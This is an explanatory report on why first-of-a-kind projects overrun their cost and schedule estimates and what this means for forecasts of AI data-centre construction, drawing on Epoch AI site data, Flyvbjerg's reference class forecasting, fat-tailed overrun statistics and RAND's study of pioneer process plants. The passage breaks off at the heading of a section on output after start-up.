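# First-of-a-kind project overruns and forecasts of the AI infrastructure buildout

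## What is being built and what counts as an overrun

A first-of-a-kind project has a technology, scale or combination of parts that nobody has built commercially before. Examples include new reactor designs, pioneering offshore works, factories for a new generation of chips and many spacecraft. Such projects usually cost more and take longer than planned. Technology companies are now building data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) that are larger than any before them, often on schedules of one to three years. If they follow the pattern of earlier novel projects, many will open late, and forecasts of how much computing power AI developers will have in a given year will be too high. The pattern may not hold, because a data centre has more in common with a warehouse than with a reactor. If AI systems do the planning, they might also foresee problems that human planners missed, but some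 faults may appear only when a project is built and switched on.

The phrase "AI-driven buildout" has two meanings that are easily confused. It can mean construction undertaken to run AI, including data centres, their power plants and the factories that make their chips. It can also mean any construction that AI systems design, schedule or manage. The International Energy Agency (IEA) covers both in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. It reports that the largest technology companies' capital spending passed $400 billion in 2025, much of it for data centres, and that better models and data now allow broader automation of industrial design and production. A project can fit one meaning without the other, as when an entirely human team manages the construction of a data centre or AI schedules the construction of a bridge. Here, "AI planning" refers only to the use of AI to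 design, schedule and manage physical projects.

### The parts of an AI campus

Engineers measure the size of a data centre in units of electrical power. A gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is enough for around a million American homes. Most of a data centre's power goes to its computers. The research group Epoch AI reports in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that a standard rack from the chip designer Nvidia, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds 72 AI processors and draws more than 100 kilowatts. That is about ten times as much as a common rack in an ordinary data centre.

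Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes its heat to a water loop, which carries it out of the building to large chillers. Some sites evaporate water in cooling towers, while others blow outside air over refrigerator coils and reuse most of their water. Power comes through a substation, from gas turbines on the site, or from both, and rows of diesel generators provide backup during outages. The chillers, generators and substation are large enough to identify in satellite images, which Epoch AI uses to track construction that companies do not describe in public.

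Most of the money goes to chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a typical capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the power capacity that the computing hardware needs. Of this, $26 billion pays for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works. Total facility power, which adds cooling and other overheads, is about 1.2 times IT power at sites run by the big cloud companies and 1.4 times elsewhere.

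By late 2026 the largest operating sites had only just reached a gigawatt. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI estimates IT power for November at 1,037 MW for the Anthropic–Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, 946 MW for SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee and 824 MW for OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas. About four in five such estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the ranking of these three sites is uncertain. Planned sites are much larger. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin is due to reach 2,263 MW in 2028, and Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, reported a lease on a campus several times larger than Fairwater.

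### From site purchase to full power

*From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) divides a project into planning, construction, grid connection and operation. During planning the developer secures land and finance, contracts for electricity and materials, and asks the grid operator for a connection. The operator works out whether its lines and substations can carry the load, and the request joins a queue. The wait now exceeds five years in some regions, according to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026).

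A data centre typically takes 18 to 36 months to build. Song and colleagues compare this with 5 to 10 years for grid work, and they note cases where a developer finished a building but could not connect it. They put the time from planning to connection at ten years in Amsterdam and Tokyo, seven in Virginia, two and a half in Dallas and two in Mumbai. The Dallas figure is within the normal range for construction alone, so the grid need not delay a project there.

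Some equipment takes longer to obtain than the building takes to construct. *The IEA Weighs in*, a summary of the agency's findings, gives a wait of two to three years for transformers, and Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of four to seven years for new gas turbines. A developer who wants to open in two years must therefore have ordered early, bought someone else's place in the queue, or found another source of power.

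Once the roof is on, crews fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. Epoch AI assumes, in the notes to its data on build-out speeds, that first operation comes 150 days after the roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment has not arrived. Commissioning, the testing of a finished installation until it works as a whole, comes near the end. The data centre and the grid operator also test the connection together, and Song and colleagues warn that unforeseen events during these tests can cause delays. Such "unknown unknowns", problems missing from the planners' lists of risks, are hard to schedule for because nobody can say in advance how long the repair will take.

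Energisation is the moment a site receives the electrical power it needs to run, and it can be hard to date. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *马斯克宣布 SpaceX Colossus 2 数据中心接入美国最大公共电网，新增近 1 吉瓦供电* (2026) that Colossus 2 ran on its own generators and a large battery system before the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a public power supplier, connected it to the grid. Elon Musk put the added supply at almost 1 GW. A few days earlier, Voltgrid News had noted in *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) that TVA had given no figure and that its last documented approval was for more than 100 MW. Epoch AI was already counting 946 MW of computing capacity at the site in early November, so dating energisation from the grid connection would place it long after the machines began to work.

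Other developers plan for this order of events from the start. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers (2026)* describes a campus that opens on its own gas turbines, joins the grid later, and then supplies more buildings through the circuit breakers that had served the turbines. However, the IEA calculates that a site relying on its own gas plant must build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand requires, and doubts that the method is reliably faster while turbines are scarce.

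Campuses open building by building, so their build time can be measured in several ways. *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers (2026)* gives one to two years for new capacity at the largest operators and two to three for a typical data centre. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power, a range that included projections for unfinished sites. The grid operators' five to ten years is consistent with these figures because it covers a period that starts earlier or ends later. Build times are also hard to compare because some companies call a site operational when it first draws power and others when the first cluster of computers is online.

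### Overrun, slip and baseline

A cost overrun is the final cost minus an earlier estimate, expressed as a percentage of that estimate. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2002) applied this definition to 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects. The final cost and the estimate have to be in constant prices. Otherwise three years of 4% inflation would show up as a 12% overrun on a project that went exactly to plan. A schedule slip is the time a project took beyond its planned duration, in months or as a percentage of that duration. Overruns and slips are both measured against a dated estimate, called the baseline.

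The choice of baseline can affect the measured overrun more than anything that happens on the site. In an invented example, an owner announces a campus at $8 billion, to open in 24 months. Nine months later, with a proper design complete, the board approves $10 billion. Six months after that, the owner signs a construction contract for $12.5 billion, including a reserve for surprises. The campus opens in month 36 and costs $12 billion. All figures are in constant prices.

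| Baseline | Date of estimate | Estimated cost | Planned opening | Cost overrun | Schedule slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Month 0 | $8 billion | Month 24 | 50% | 12 months (50%) |
| Approved budget | Month 9 | $10 billion | Month 30 | 20% | 6 months (29%) |
| Construction contract | Month 15 | $12.5 billion | Month 35 | −4% | 1 month (5%) |

The contractor can truthfully report a saving, and a journalist with the original press release can just as truthfully report an overrun of half.

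Flyvbjerg and colleagues measure overruns from the estimate at the decision to build, which corresponds to the approved budget in this report. Project promoters have objected that early estimates are bound to be rough and that projects change. Los Angeles, for example, added safer crossings, better sidewalks and fences to its Blue Line light railway, so the finished line differed from the one in the estimate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer that the early figure's accuracy matters because decision-makers had only that figure to go on. They add that honest errors would run in both directions, whereas most estimates in their sample were too low, and that promoters often leave out foreseeable items such as safety works to get a project approved. Their reply is persuasive for judging decisions, but the contract is a fairer baseline for judging how well a builder performed.

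Even the decision to build can be hard to date. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects (2013)* separates the formal decision from the "real" one, the earlier point when the parties had in practice committed themselves. Estimates at that earlier point are usually lower, so overruns measured from it are larger. An AI company that has ordered turbines and signed a lease before its board votes has likewise committed itself before the formal decision.

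The size of an overrun also depends on which costs are counted. *Megaprojects and Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Bruzelius and Rothengatter, 2003) reports that the Channel Tunnel's construction costs were 80% over forecast and its financing costs 140% over. For an AI campus, the most important choice is whether to include the chips. On Epoch AI's figures, a 50% overrun on construction would raise the total cost of a gigawatt from $38 billion to $44 billion, or only 16%, if hardware prices held steady. An owner could therefore report a much smaller overrun by quoting the total cost instead of the construction cost.

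A change of units can also look like a change in cost. Epoch AI put the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power in its 2025 announcement, and at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power in its later methodology. Epoch AI takes IT power to be 1.14 times server power, so the earlier figure is equivalent to about $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power. The change of units therefore accounts for nearly all of the apparent 14% fall.

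A change of scope can hide an overrun. The developer Crusoe cut its Goodnight campus in Texas from seven planned buildings to as few as three or four, and the smaller campus may well come in under the original total while costing more per megawatt. Outsiders would struggle to detect this. Epoch AI estimates each site's cost by multiplying its power by a standard price per watt, which can't show whether a particular owner overspent. Dates are easier to check, since satellite images show whether a roof or a row of chillers is there. For AI campuses, the public evidence on schedule slip is therefore much better than the evidence on cost overrun.

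### Four kinds of novelty

The opposite of a first-of-a-kind project is an nth-of-a-kind project, which repeats a design already built several times, ideally by the same team. Most projects fall between the two, so it helps to ask separately whether the technology, scale, site and team are new. Forecasters who base a prediction on the results of similar past projects, called a "reference class", need to know in which of these respects the past projects resemble the new one.

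New technology means equipment or methods without a commercial track record, and AI campuses use a fair amount of it. The IEA reports that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025 and should rise another fourfold by 2027. It also reports that the load from servers can swing by more than half of rated capacity within a second. Some operators are also pursuing small modular reactors, which are newer still. Their conditional agreements with reactor projects grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

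New scale means familiar parts in a size or number that nobody has assembled before. Projects at the frontier are always at a new scale. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A new site brings its own ground conditions, permits, neighbours and grid, and the spread from two years in Mumbai to ten in Amsterdam suggests how much the grid can matter.

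A new team is one whose developer, contractors and suppliers have not delivered this kind of project together. Its project can overrun badly even when the technology is well established elsewhere. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Cantarelli, Molin and colleagues, 2012) studied 78 projects and found an average overrun of 16.5%. The largest was 164%, on the Tweede Heinenoordtunnel. Other countries had bored tunnels for generations, but this was the first in the Netherlands, and Cantarelli and colleagues think the added complexity explains part of the overrun.

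Under the definition at the start, a new site or team does not by itself make a project first-of-a-kind, though either can spoil the benefits of repetition. Amazon seems to have kept many of those benefits, since its designs are similar enough that Epoch AI's researchers confirmed an Amazon data centre in Mississippi by matching its buildings to a campus they already knew in Indiana. Repetition helps less when the copies are built at the same time. Stargate, the $500 billion programme of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, had one site operating and six more under construction in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). That schedule leaves little time to apply lessons from one site to the next.

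Some parts of a single campus can be routine to build while others are new. Epoch AI puts each building at Abilene at about 147 MW of facility power, so the planned 1.2 GW amounts to roughly eight copies of one building. The crew will have built seven of them before finishing the eighth, but the power system has no earlier run at that size, and it must supply all eight together, first from gas turbines on the site and then from the Texas grid.

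## Forecasting a project from the record of similar ones

An engineer can forecast the opening date of a power system like Abilene's by adding up the time for each task in the plan, or by looking up how long comparable systems took. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended the second method in 1979. They argued that forecasters study the case in front of them and neglect "distributional information", the spread of results in similar cases. Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo later called a forecast from the project's own details the "inside view" and one from the results of similar projects the "outside view".

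*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's experience on a team of academics and teachers in Israel who were writing a high-school curriculum for a new subject. Each member wrote down an estimate of how long the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that the rest had needed seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly weaker than average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

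The expert already knew this record when the team made its first estimates but hadn't thought to use it. Lovallo and Kahneman describe a similar effect among new college students, who on average expected to do better than 84% of their peers. A second group answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores before rating themselves, and their ratings were about 20% lower, though still overconfident.

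Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster first chooses a class of past projects, broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough that its projects resemble the new one. The forecaster then works out the distribution of their overruns or delays and places the new project in it. This usually means moving the planners' best guess toward the class average and widening the range around it.

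Flyvbjerg (2009), in *Survival of the Un-fittest*, argues that past projects show how often geological and safety problems occur and what they cost, even though nobody can foresee exactly which ones will strike a given project. A forecaster can therefore use a good reference class to estimate the cost of unknown unknowns without identifying them, as long as the new project's surprises are about as costly as the old ones.

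That condition is hardest to meet for first-of-a-kind projects. Flyvbjerg accepts that unfamiliar technologies have few precedents, but says most projects are new only to the people building them. *Uniqueness Trap* (2025) describes a Swedish official who had to estimate the cost of dismantling nuclear plants when no country had yet run such a programme. The official used Flyvbjerg's data on roads, bridges, tunnels and railways to set a floor, so that the nuclear industry could start paying and the government could adjust the payments as it learned more. A floor doesn't show how much to add for novelty. Researchers at RAND measured that directly in pioneer process plants.

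Kahneman's expert also remembered the teams that gave up, but a distribution drawn from a database of finished projects leaves out abandoned plants because they have no final cost to record.

### Reading an uplift from a distribution

An uplift is the percentage a planner adds to a cost estimate to reduce the chance of exceeding the new total to a chosen level. Flyvbjerg and the consulting firm Cowi calculated uplifts for Britain's Department for Transport, which began to require them in August 2004. For roads, they used 172 finished projects and measured each overrun in constant prices against the estimate at the decision to build. Eighty per cent of these projects had overrun by 32% or less, so a planner who accepts a 20% risk of overrun adds 32%. In general, the uplift for an accepted risk r is Q(1 − r), where Q(p) is the smallest overrun that at least a share p of past projects stayed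 within.

| Project type | Uplift at 50% risk of overrun | Uplift at 20% risk of overrun | £100 million estimate becomes, at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% | £132 million |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% | £155 million |
| Rail | 40% | 57% | £157 million |

Cutting the risk of a cost overrun to 10% requires an uplift of 45% for roads and 68% for rail. Flyvbjerg's worked example contains an error. He raises a £300 million metro estimate to £504 million for a 20% risk, but the 57% uplift for that risk gives £471 million. The £504 million matches the 68% uplift for a 10% risk.

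Flyvbjerg advised in 2006 that an owner of many projects could accept a 50% risk of overrun on each, since savings on some would pay for overruns on others, but that the owner of a single project should choose 10% or 20%. Accepting a 50% risk means budgeting for the median overrun, which is slightly too low for a large portfolio because a few large overruns pull the average above the median. Roads in his data overran by 20.4% on average, against a median of 15%. An owner of 100 roads estimated at £100 million each would set aside £11.5 billion but should expect to spend about £12 billion. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues say in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018) that portfolio managers use the average instead.

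The engineering firm Ove Arup made the first recorded use of the British uplifts in October 2004, when it reviewed a planned tram line in Edinburgh for the Scottish Parliament. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Using the rail uplifts, Arup estimated £357 million for a 50% risk of overrun and £400 million for a 20% risk. It thought even these figures were low, because Flyvbjerg and Cowi had calculated the uplifts for projects at a later stage of approval.

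In Hong Kong road projects, earlier estimates needed larger uplifts. Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016), in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects*, collected estimates for 25 roads at three stages. At the first stage, when the government had accepted a project in broad terms, limiting the risk of an overrun to 20% required uplifts of 44% for cost and 75% for duration. By the last, when the project was ready for tender, the uplifts had fallen to 14% and 26%. The Department for Transport's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* likewise adds data from earlier business cases. An uplift measured at board approval will probably be too small for the opening date in a company's first press release.

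### The record by project type

Flyvbjerg's database has grown from 258 transport projects to more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, gives average cost overruns for 25 project types, and Friedemann's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy* reproduces long extracts from the book. Nuclear plants overran by 120% on average, hydroelectric dams by 75%, fossil-fuel plants by 16%, wind farms by 13%, transmission lines by 8% and solar farms by 1%. These figures exclude inflation and use a baseline set just before the final decision to invest. The overruns would be larger if measured from early announcements.

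Fewer figures have been published on schedules than on costs. Nuclear plants took 65% longer than planned. The 863 roads in 34 countries that formed the comparison group for the Hong Kong study took 38% longer than planned on average, nearly twice their average cost overrun of 20%. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a project type's delays are similar in size to its cost overruns.

Data centres are not among the 25 types. The table includes major buildings, with an average overrun of 62%, and information technology (IT), with 73%, but the IT category covers computer systems, not the buildings that house them. Data-centre records exist elsewhere. Atif Ansar, one of Flyvbjerg's co-authors, told Fierce Network in *Optimism could kill the data center boom* that nine in ten data centres are late.

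In *Beyond economies of scale* (2025), Sovacool and colleagues found a similar ranking in a separate dataset of 662 energy projects in 83 countries. The average project cost 40% more than expected and finished almost two years late. Nuclear plants had the largest overruns, at 102.5% on average, while solar farms and transmission lines did best. Projects above about 1,560 MW had a markedly higher risk of overrun. Because the two datasets agree, the gap between reactors and solar farms is less likely to come from how Flyvbjerg chose his projects.

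### Fat tails

Types of projects can differ in risk in ways that their average overruns don't show. In the 2023 table, 55% of nuclear plants overran by at least 50%, and their average overrun was 204%. For IT projects, 18% overran by that much, with an average overrun of 447%. A distribution has a fat tail when extreme overruns are common enough to dominate the average.

Statisticians often describe such a tail with the Pareto law, P(X > x) = (x/m)^(−α), for x above the minimum m. X is the actual cost divided by the estimated cost, so a value of 1.5 is a 50% overrun. The exponent α sets how quickly extreme results become rare. Doubling x cuts the chance of exceeding it to a quarter if α is 2, but only to a half if α is 1.

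The mean of X equals m plus the area under the curve P(X > x) from m upwards. When α is greater than 1, that area is m/(α − 1), so the mean is αm/(α − 1). When α is 1, projects that cost between two and four times m are half as common as those that cost between one and two times m, but twice as expensive, so both groups add the same amount to the mean. Every further doubling of the cost range adds that amount again, without end, so the mean is infinite. It is also infinite when α is below 1, because each group then adds more than the last. The variance, which measures spread using squared values, is infinite when α is 2 or less.

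If the fitted distribution has an infinite mean, the sample average will not stabilize as data accumulate, because one new extreme overrun can change it substantially. Any real project still has a finite cost, because its owner eventually runs out of money or gives up.

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2026), in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, fitted the Pareto law to 23 project types and found that only IT had an α of 1 or less. Percival, in *When IT Projects Go Wild*, gives IT's α as 0.92, based on 5,360 IT projects in a dataset of 11,011 projects. Only about 41% of the IT projects exceeded their budgets, compared with 97% of nuclear plants. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) had already reported that part of the IT tail was too fat for a mean to exist. That paper puts the threshold for a mean at an α of 2 rather than 1, apparently because its α is the exponent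 of the probability density, which is larger by one.

The published average overrun for IT projects has risen, roughly as this would suggest. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found an average of 27% across 1,471 projects, and the 2023 table lists 73%. A different mix of projects may account for part of the rise.

A planner can still read off an uplift when the mean is infinite, because every distribution has percentiles. For IT projects, an uplift of less than 50% is enough to bring the risk of exceeding the budget down to 20%, since only 18% of projects overran by more than 50%. A lower risk is harder to reach, as the table below illustrates by assuming that 18% of projects overrun by more than 50% and that the Pareto law holds from there on.

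| Accepted risk of overrun | Uplift if α = 3 | Uplift if α = 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 184% |
| 5% | 130% | 504% |
| 1% | 293% | about 3,400% |

No owner would approve the last figure, so owners can't budget for very high certainty on projects with such a tail. Pooling many projects also helps less than usual, because one disastrous overrun can exceed the savings on all the others. Even if α were 1.05, which would make the mean finite, the uplift for a 1% risk would still be about 2,250%.

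### Tests of accuracy

*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) tested the method against its main alternatives on 56 real projects. These included Monte Carlo simulation, which draws thousands of random outcomes from ranges that the planners supply, and earned value management, which extrapolates from a project's cost and progress so far. Reference class forecasting did best for both cost and time.

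In a follow-up on choosing the reference class, *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021) interviewed 76 project managers about what makes projects similar and drew six properties from their answers. Servranckx and colleagues then tested the method's accuracy on 52 real projects by cross-validation, forecasting some projects from the others. Both samples are small, and Vanhoucke worked on both studies. The studies support the method where good comparisons exist, but they are weak evidence about reactors or gigawatt campuses.

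Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok tested the Hong Kong uplifts in a way that almost any set of overruns would pass. They removed each of 18 roads in turn, calculated uplifts from the other 17, and checked whether these would have covered the removed road's overrun. The uplift for a 50% risk was enough for nine of the 18 roads, and the uplift for a 20% risk was enough for 14, close to the intended 50% and 80%. But the median of the other 17 overruns is always higher than the removed road's if that road is in the lower half of the group, and lower if it is in the upper half, so the first count has to be nine. By the same reasoning, the second has to be 13 or 14. A real test would have to apply the uplifts to roads that the government built afterwards.

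An official at Britain's Department for Transport told Flyvbjerg in 2012 that costs were staying under control and that the uplifts added to budgets had become too high compared with actual spending. Raising every budget should reduce overruns even if the forecasts are no better. The comment that the uplifts were too high is more informative, because it suggests that planners had improved or that the old reference class no longer fitted.

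In their 2018 article, Flyvbjerg and colleagues claim support from a dozen independent evaluations. They cite nine alongside the claim, three of them by Batselier alone or with Vanhoucke.

### The dispute over baselines, samples and causes

That article replied to *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018), in which the construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked Flyvbjerg's data, his explanation of overruns and his forecasting method. They objected that measuring overruns from the decision to build inflates them, and preferred to measure from the contract price. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that each baseline suits a different purpose.

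Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also pointed out that no international standard sets how detailed an estimate must be when a government decides to build. A 20% overrun on an estimate made from a sketch is a better performance than a 20% overrun on one made from a finished design, so a reference class that mixes the two will not fit either kind of estimate well. One reply is that percentage overruns are comparable even where costs are not, but percentages remove differences in currency and price level, not differences in how detailed the estimates were.

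Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui called the original sample of 258 projects unrepresentative, said it should have had 383, and accused Flyvbjerg of cherry-picking. Flyvbjerg and colleagues respond that the 2002 study itself warned that the sample was probably unrepresentative. They expect it to understate overruns, because well-run projects keep better records and managers with bad results have reasons to hide them. They also report that samples of 806 and 2,062 projects confirmed the early results. They are right that a sample doesn't need exactly 383 projects, but their appeal to statistical significance doesn't settle the dispute, because significance can rule out chance but not a biased choice of projects. They answer the cherry-picking charge by saying that they used every project with valid and reliable data and that their critics must prove otherwise. Outsiders can hardly do so while non-disclosure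 agreements keep much of the data private.

Flyvbjerg has the stronger case on how common overruns are. In his sample, 86% of projects went over budget. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui countered with the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, which concluded that most Australian transport projects came in close to their announced costs. In its main dataset of 542 projects, 34% overran. But Grattan's researchers had removed 56 projects with very large overruns, which are the cases a planner most needs to know about when the record is fat-tailed. They also assumed no early overrun where early costs were missing. Among 51 projects for which they collected the data by hand, 65% overran. Love's own 2012 study found that 55 of 58 Australian projects had exceeded their contract budgets.

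Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui thought that covering all uncertainty with one uplift was a gross oversimplification, and cited the Edinburgh tram as a failure of the method. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agree that an uplift simplifies, but say that it performs better on average than more detailed methods. They add that the tram's planners later went back to conventional estimates, and that a budget with a 20% risk of overrun should be exceeded one time in five. A single success doesn't prove that the method works either, so it matters that there have been few proper tests.

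The deepest disagreement is about what causes overruns. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui blame changes of scope and the complexity of large projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that these are only intermediate causes, because planners know that scope tends to grow and still allow too little for it, either from optimism or to win approval. Their main evidence is that estimates are too low far more often than too high, and that planners have admitted in interviews that they skewed their figures or kept quiet about budgets they knew were too small.

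The interviews are good evidence that some planners misled their funders. The one-sided errors are weaker evidence, because choosing projects with low estimates can produce them even when planners are honest. Suppose ten towns each plan a tram that will really cost £100 million, and their honest estimates are spread evenly from £80 million to £120 million. If the government funds the three with the lowest estimates, all three will overrun, although the ten estimates as a group were unbiased. Flyvbjerg questioned the role of optimism in 2009. He noted that most experiments on it took place in simple, non-professional settings, and thought it unlikely that a whole profession would repeat the same mistake for decades.

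A forecaster can apply an uplift without knowing what caused past overruns, but has to assume that the same causes will affect the next project as strongly. If city projects overran because cities used low estimates to compete for grants, a company that spends its own money on a data centre might overrun less. The company would not have that advantage if the overruns came from design changes during construction, particularly when a new generation of chips arrives before the building is finished.

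## How much novelty adds: the RAND study of pioneer process plants

Flyvbjerg's averages for each project type combine first plants with later copies. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, instead compared plants by how much of their technology was new. They did the study for the US Department of Energy, which wanted to know what plants making liquid fuel from coal and oil shale would actually cost. Cost estimates for such plants had risen for a decade, even after adjusting for inflation.

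*A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979) surveyed the literature on weapons, public works and energy plants. In all three fields, the main sources of error in cost estimates were vague plans, later changes to the system and technical innovation. Companies had built too few synthetic-fuel plants to measure these effects statistically, so *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) studied similar plants in the chemical, oil and minerals industries. These process plants turn raw materials into a product through linked equipment, such as reactors and separators.

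### The plants and their estimates

Thirty-four firms gave RAND confidential data on 44 plants in the United States and Canada, about 400 items per plant. Most of the plants used some new technology, and a few were routine plants for comparison. The team had 106 usable cost estimates covering 40 plants, and usable production records for 43.

Merrow and colleagues divided each estimate by the plant's final cost. This estimate ratio is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0.5 for a plant that cost twice its estimate. Before dividing, they converted both figures to 1980 prices and adjusted the estimate if the owner had later chosen a different capacity or product. They also subtracted the cost of strikes, bad weather and regulations introduced after the estimate. The remaining error came from the project itself.

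| Stage of estimate | Number of estimates | Ratio that industry expected | Average ratio | Overrun at that ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 7 | 0.60 to 1.40 | 0.49 | 104% |
| Early project definition | 18 | 0.70 to 1.30 | 0.62 | 61% |
| End of project definition | 30 | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.78 | 28% |
| Engineering partly complete | 27 | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.83 | 20% |
| Engineering nearly complete | 24 | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.93 | 8% |

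The estimate at the end of project definition is closest to Flyvbjerg's baseline, the decision to build. Managers used it to approve the full engineering design, which could take a tenth of the plant's total cost, and they rarely cancelled the project after that. These were private firms, so competition for public grants is unlikely to explain their low estimates. This makes it less likely that companies building data centres with their own money will avoid large overruns.

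Some of the pressure came from inside the firms. In several cases, managers rejected an estimate as too high, and the estimators cut the reserve for surprises and made more optimistic assumptions. The reduced estimates were even further from the final cost. RAND left them out of its analysis, so the ratios above slightly understate how wrong the approved figures were.

The last column of the table also understates the average overrun. Suppose the ratio of estimated to actual cost is 1.0 for one estimate and 0.2 for another. The average ratio is 0.6, which implies an overrun of 67%, but the actual overruns are zero and 400%, an average of 200%. Merrow and colleagues first divided actual cost by estimated cost, then inverted the ratio because a few extremely poor estimates had too much influence on the results. This made the statistics more stable, but it hides the extreme overruns that give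 a distribution a fat tail.

Before RAND's adjustments, the average estimate fell 27% short of the final cost. Inflation, new regulations, bad weather, strikes and other events outside the firms' control explained only about a quarter of that gap, though executives often blamed overruns on them. The RAND team had expected regulation to matter a great deal, because nearly all the plants dated from the 1970s, and wrote that they were "almost completely wrong". New rules had made plants more expensive, but estimators had anticipated most of them. The firms themselves reported what strikes and regulations had cost them, and they had little reason to understate those costs. However, RAND could not measure the cost of poor management, so that cost is included in the other three quarters.

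### An equation for cost

Merrow and colleagues then looked for features of a plant that predicted its estimate ratio. Their first regression, an equation fitted to all 106 estimates, used three:

R = 1.182 − 0.00336N − 0.0207I − 0.0671D

R is the estimate ratio. N is the percentage of the estimated cost that is for technology never before used commercially. I is the severity of problems with impurities during development, which the firms' engineers rated from 0 to 5. Impurities can build up when a plant recycles material through the same equipment, and then corrode the metal or disable the catalysts. D measures how well the owner had defined the project, from 2 (best) to 8 (worst). It combines the progress of the engineering with the quality of information about the site, including its soil, layout, and environmental and safety requirements.

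The equation accounted for 73% of the variation in the ratio. For a routine plant with no new technology, no impurity problems and a definition score of 4, it gives 1.182 − 0.268 = 0.914, which means the plant should cost about 9% more than its estimate. For a pioneer plant with half its cost in new technology, an impurity score of 3 and a definition score of 6, it gives 1.182 − 0.168 − 0.062 − 0.403 = 0.549, which means the plant should cost about 1.8 times its estimate.

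The two plants differ in definition as well as novelty. The next table separates the effects by giving both plants the same definition score.

| Definition score | Expected overrun, routine plant | Expected overrun, pioneer plant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (best) | −5% | 22% |
| 4 | 9% | 46% |
| 6 | 28% | 82% |

At a score of 4, the new technology and its impurities raise the expected overrun from 9% to 46%. An owner can avoid much of this overrun by planning more thoroughly before fixing a budget, but even with the best definition, the pioneer plant still has an expected overrun of 22%.

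A fuller version of the equation raised R² to 0.83:

R = 1.122 − 0.00297N − 0.0213I − 0.0114C + 0.00111L − kD

C is the number of linked steps in the plant. L is the percentage of three easily forgotten items that the estimate included: land, initial stocks and spare parts, and staff costs before opening. RAND suspected that L mattered mainly as a sign of how detailed the whole estimate was. The multiplier k is 0.0401 for a process that has reached large-scale demonstration or commercial use and 0.0636 for one still in research and development, so poor definition adds more to the overrun when the process is unproven.

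If the same pioneer plant has six steps and an L of 36, both close to the sample averages, it should cost about 56% more than its estimate when the process has reached the demonstration stage. If the process is still in research, the plant should cost twice its estimate. The equation's standard error, the typical size of its misses, is 0.083, so one standard error either way puts the research-stage plant's cost between 1.7 and 2.4 times its estimate.

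These figures probably make the equation look more accurate than it would be for a new plant. The 106 estimates came from only 40 plants, and errors in estimates of the same plant are likely to be related. The team also tried many variables, kept those that worked best, and measured accuracy on the same data. Engineers rated the impurity problems after the plants were finished, when they already knew which projects had gone badly. Merrow and colleagues warned users not to treat the coefficients as exact and advised firms to fit a similar equation to their own projects. They also warned against counting the same risk twice, since some firms had already begun adding RAND's results to their estimates.

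Size made little difference, as adding a plant's capacity or total cost to the cost equation did not improve it. Sovacool and colleagues, however, found more overruns among the largest energy projects. Both results may be right, because the plants in RAND's sample cost only $175 million on average in 1980 dollars. The RAND study is therefore better evidence about new technology than about familiar technology at a new scale.

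### Output after start-up

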